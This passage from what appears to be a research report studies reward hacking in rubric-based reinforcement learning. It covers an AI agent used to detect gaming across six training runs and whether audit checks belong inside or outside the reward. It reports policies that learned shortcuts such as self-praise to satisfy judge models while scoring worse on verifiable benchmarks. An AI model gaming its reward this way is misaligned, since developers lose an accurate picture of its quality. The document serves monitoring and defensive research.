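The agent detected gaming in all six runs. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them for the three-part format, which spread slowly. Only two estimates fell outside the ranges, by a total of 11 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined samples from 16 steps without comparing them, each missed the gaming in three of the six runs, even though one could see the scores.

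All six runs contained gaming, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also read the complete logs after training, when the shortcuts were already common. Spotting them earlier, during training, would be harder. The agent must also compare enough steps. In an exploratory run with a different model, it looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and put the start of gaming at step 631 instead of 116.

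### Inside the reward or held out of it

An extra check can hide gaming if it counts towards the reward and expose gaming if it doesn't. Redundancy makes it easier to leave a check out of the reward. If a rubric has three varied checks for the hospital instruction, the designer can reward two and keep the third for audits, while the reward still covers the requirement. If the rubric had only one check and the designer left it out, the policy would not be rewarded for giving the instruction.

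A held-out near-duplicate of a rewarded criterion would be of little use, because a trick that satisfies one would satisfy the other. The choice of judge also matters. Wang and colleagues tested the instruction-following policy that had learned self-praise and found that it scored lower than the untrained model on IFBench, which uses objectively verifiable instructions (23.7 against 31.7), and on WritingBench (3.9 against 4.5). But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares responses (10.5 against 10.3). Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge model may reward the same features that the policy had learned to exploit.

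An audit can also use an overall judgement, which overlaps with every criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the panel's preferences with and without the rubric agreed on only 27.8% of prompts. Similarly, the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* revealed a decline that the training reward had missed.

Holding out a varied check makes the reward easier to game. In the earlier example based on Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, where each check required a separate trick, honest work was worthwhile only when at least two checks were rewarded. A designer could therefore hold out one of three checks, but holding out one of two would make faking the better choice.

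Audits also need enough verdicts from judges. With 300 prompts and one held-out criterion for each, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so an audit could miss a small decline. If three reference judges marked whole rubrics of 26 criteria on the same prompts, they would need to give about 23,000 verdicts at every checkpoint.

A held-out criterion becomes less useful each time the designer acts on its result. If a designer picks the best of 24 checkpoints by held-out score, and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the winner's score could be up to 2.5 points too high on average, by the same bound as for best-of-K sampling. If the designer adds the held-out criterion to the reward to fix a problem it revealed, the policy will start to adapt to it, and the designer will need a new criterion for the next audit.
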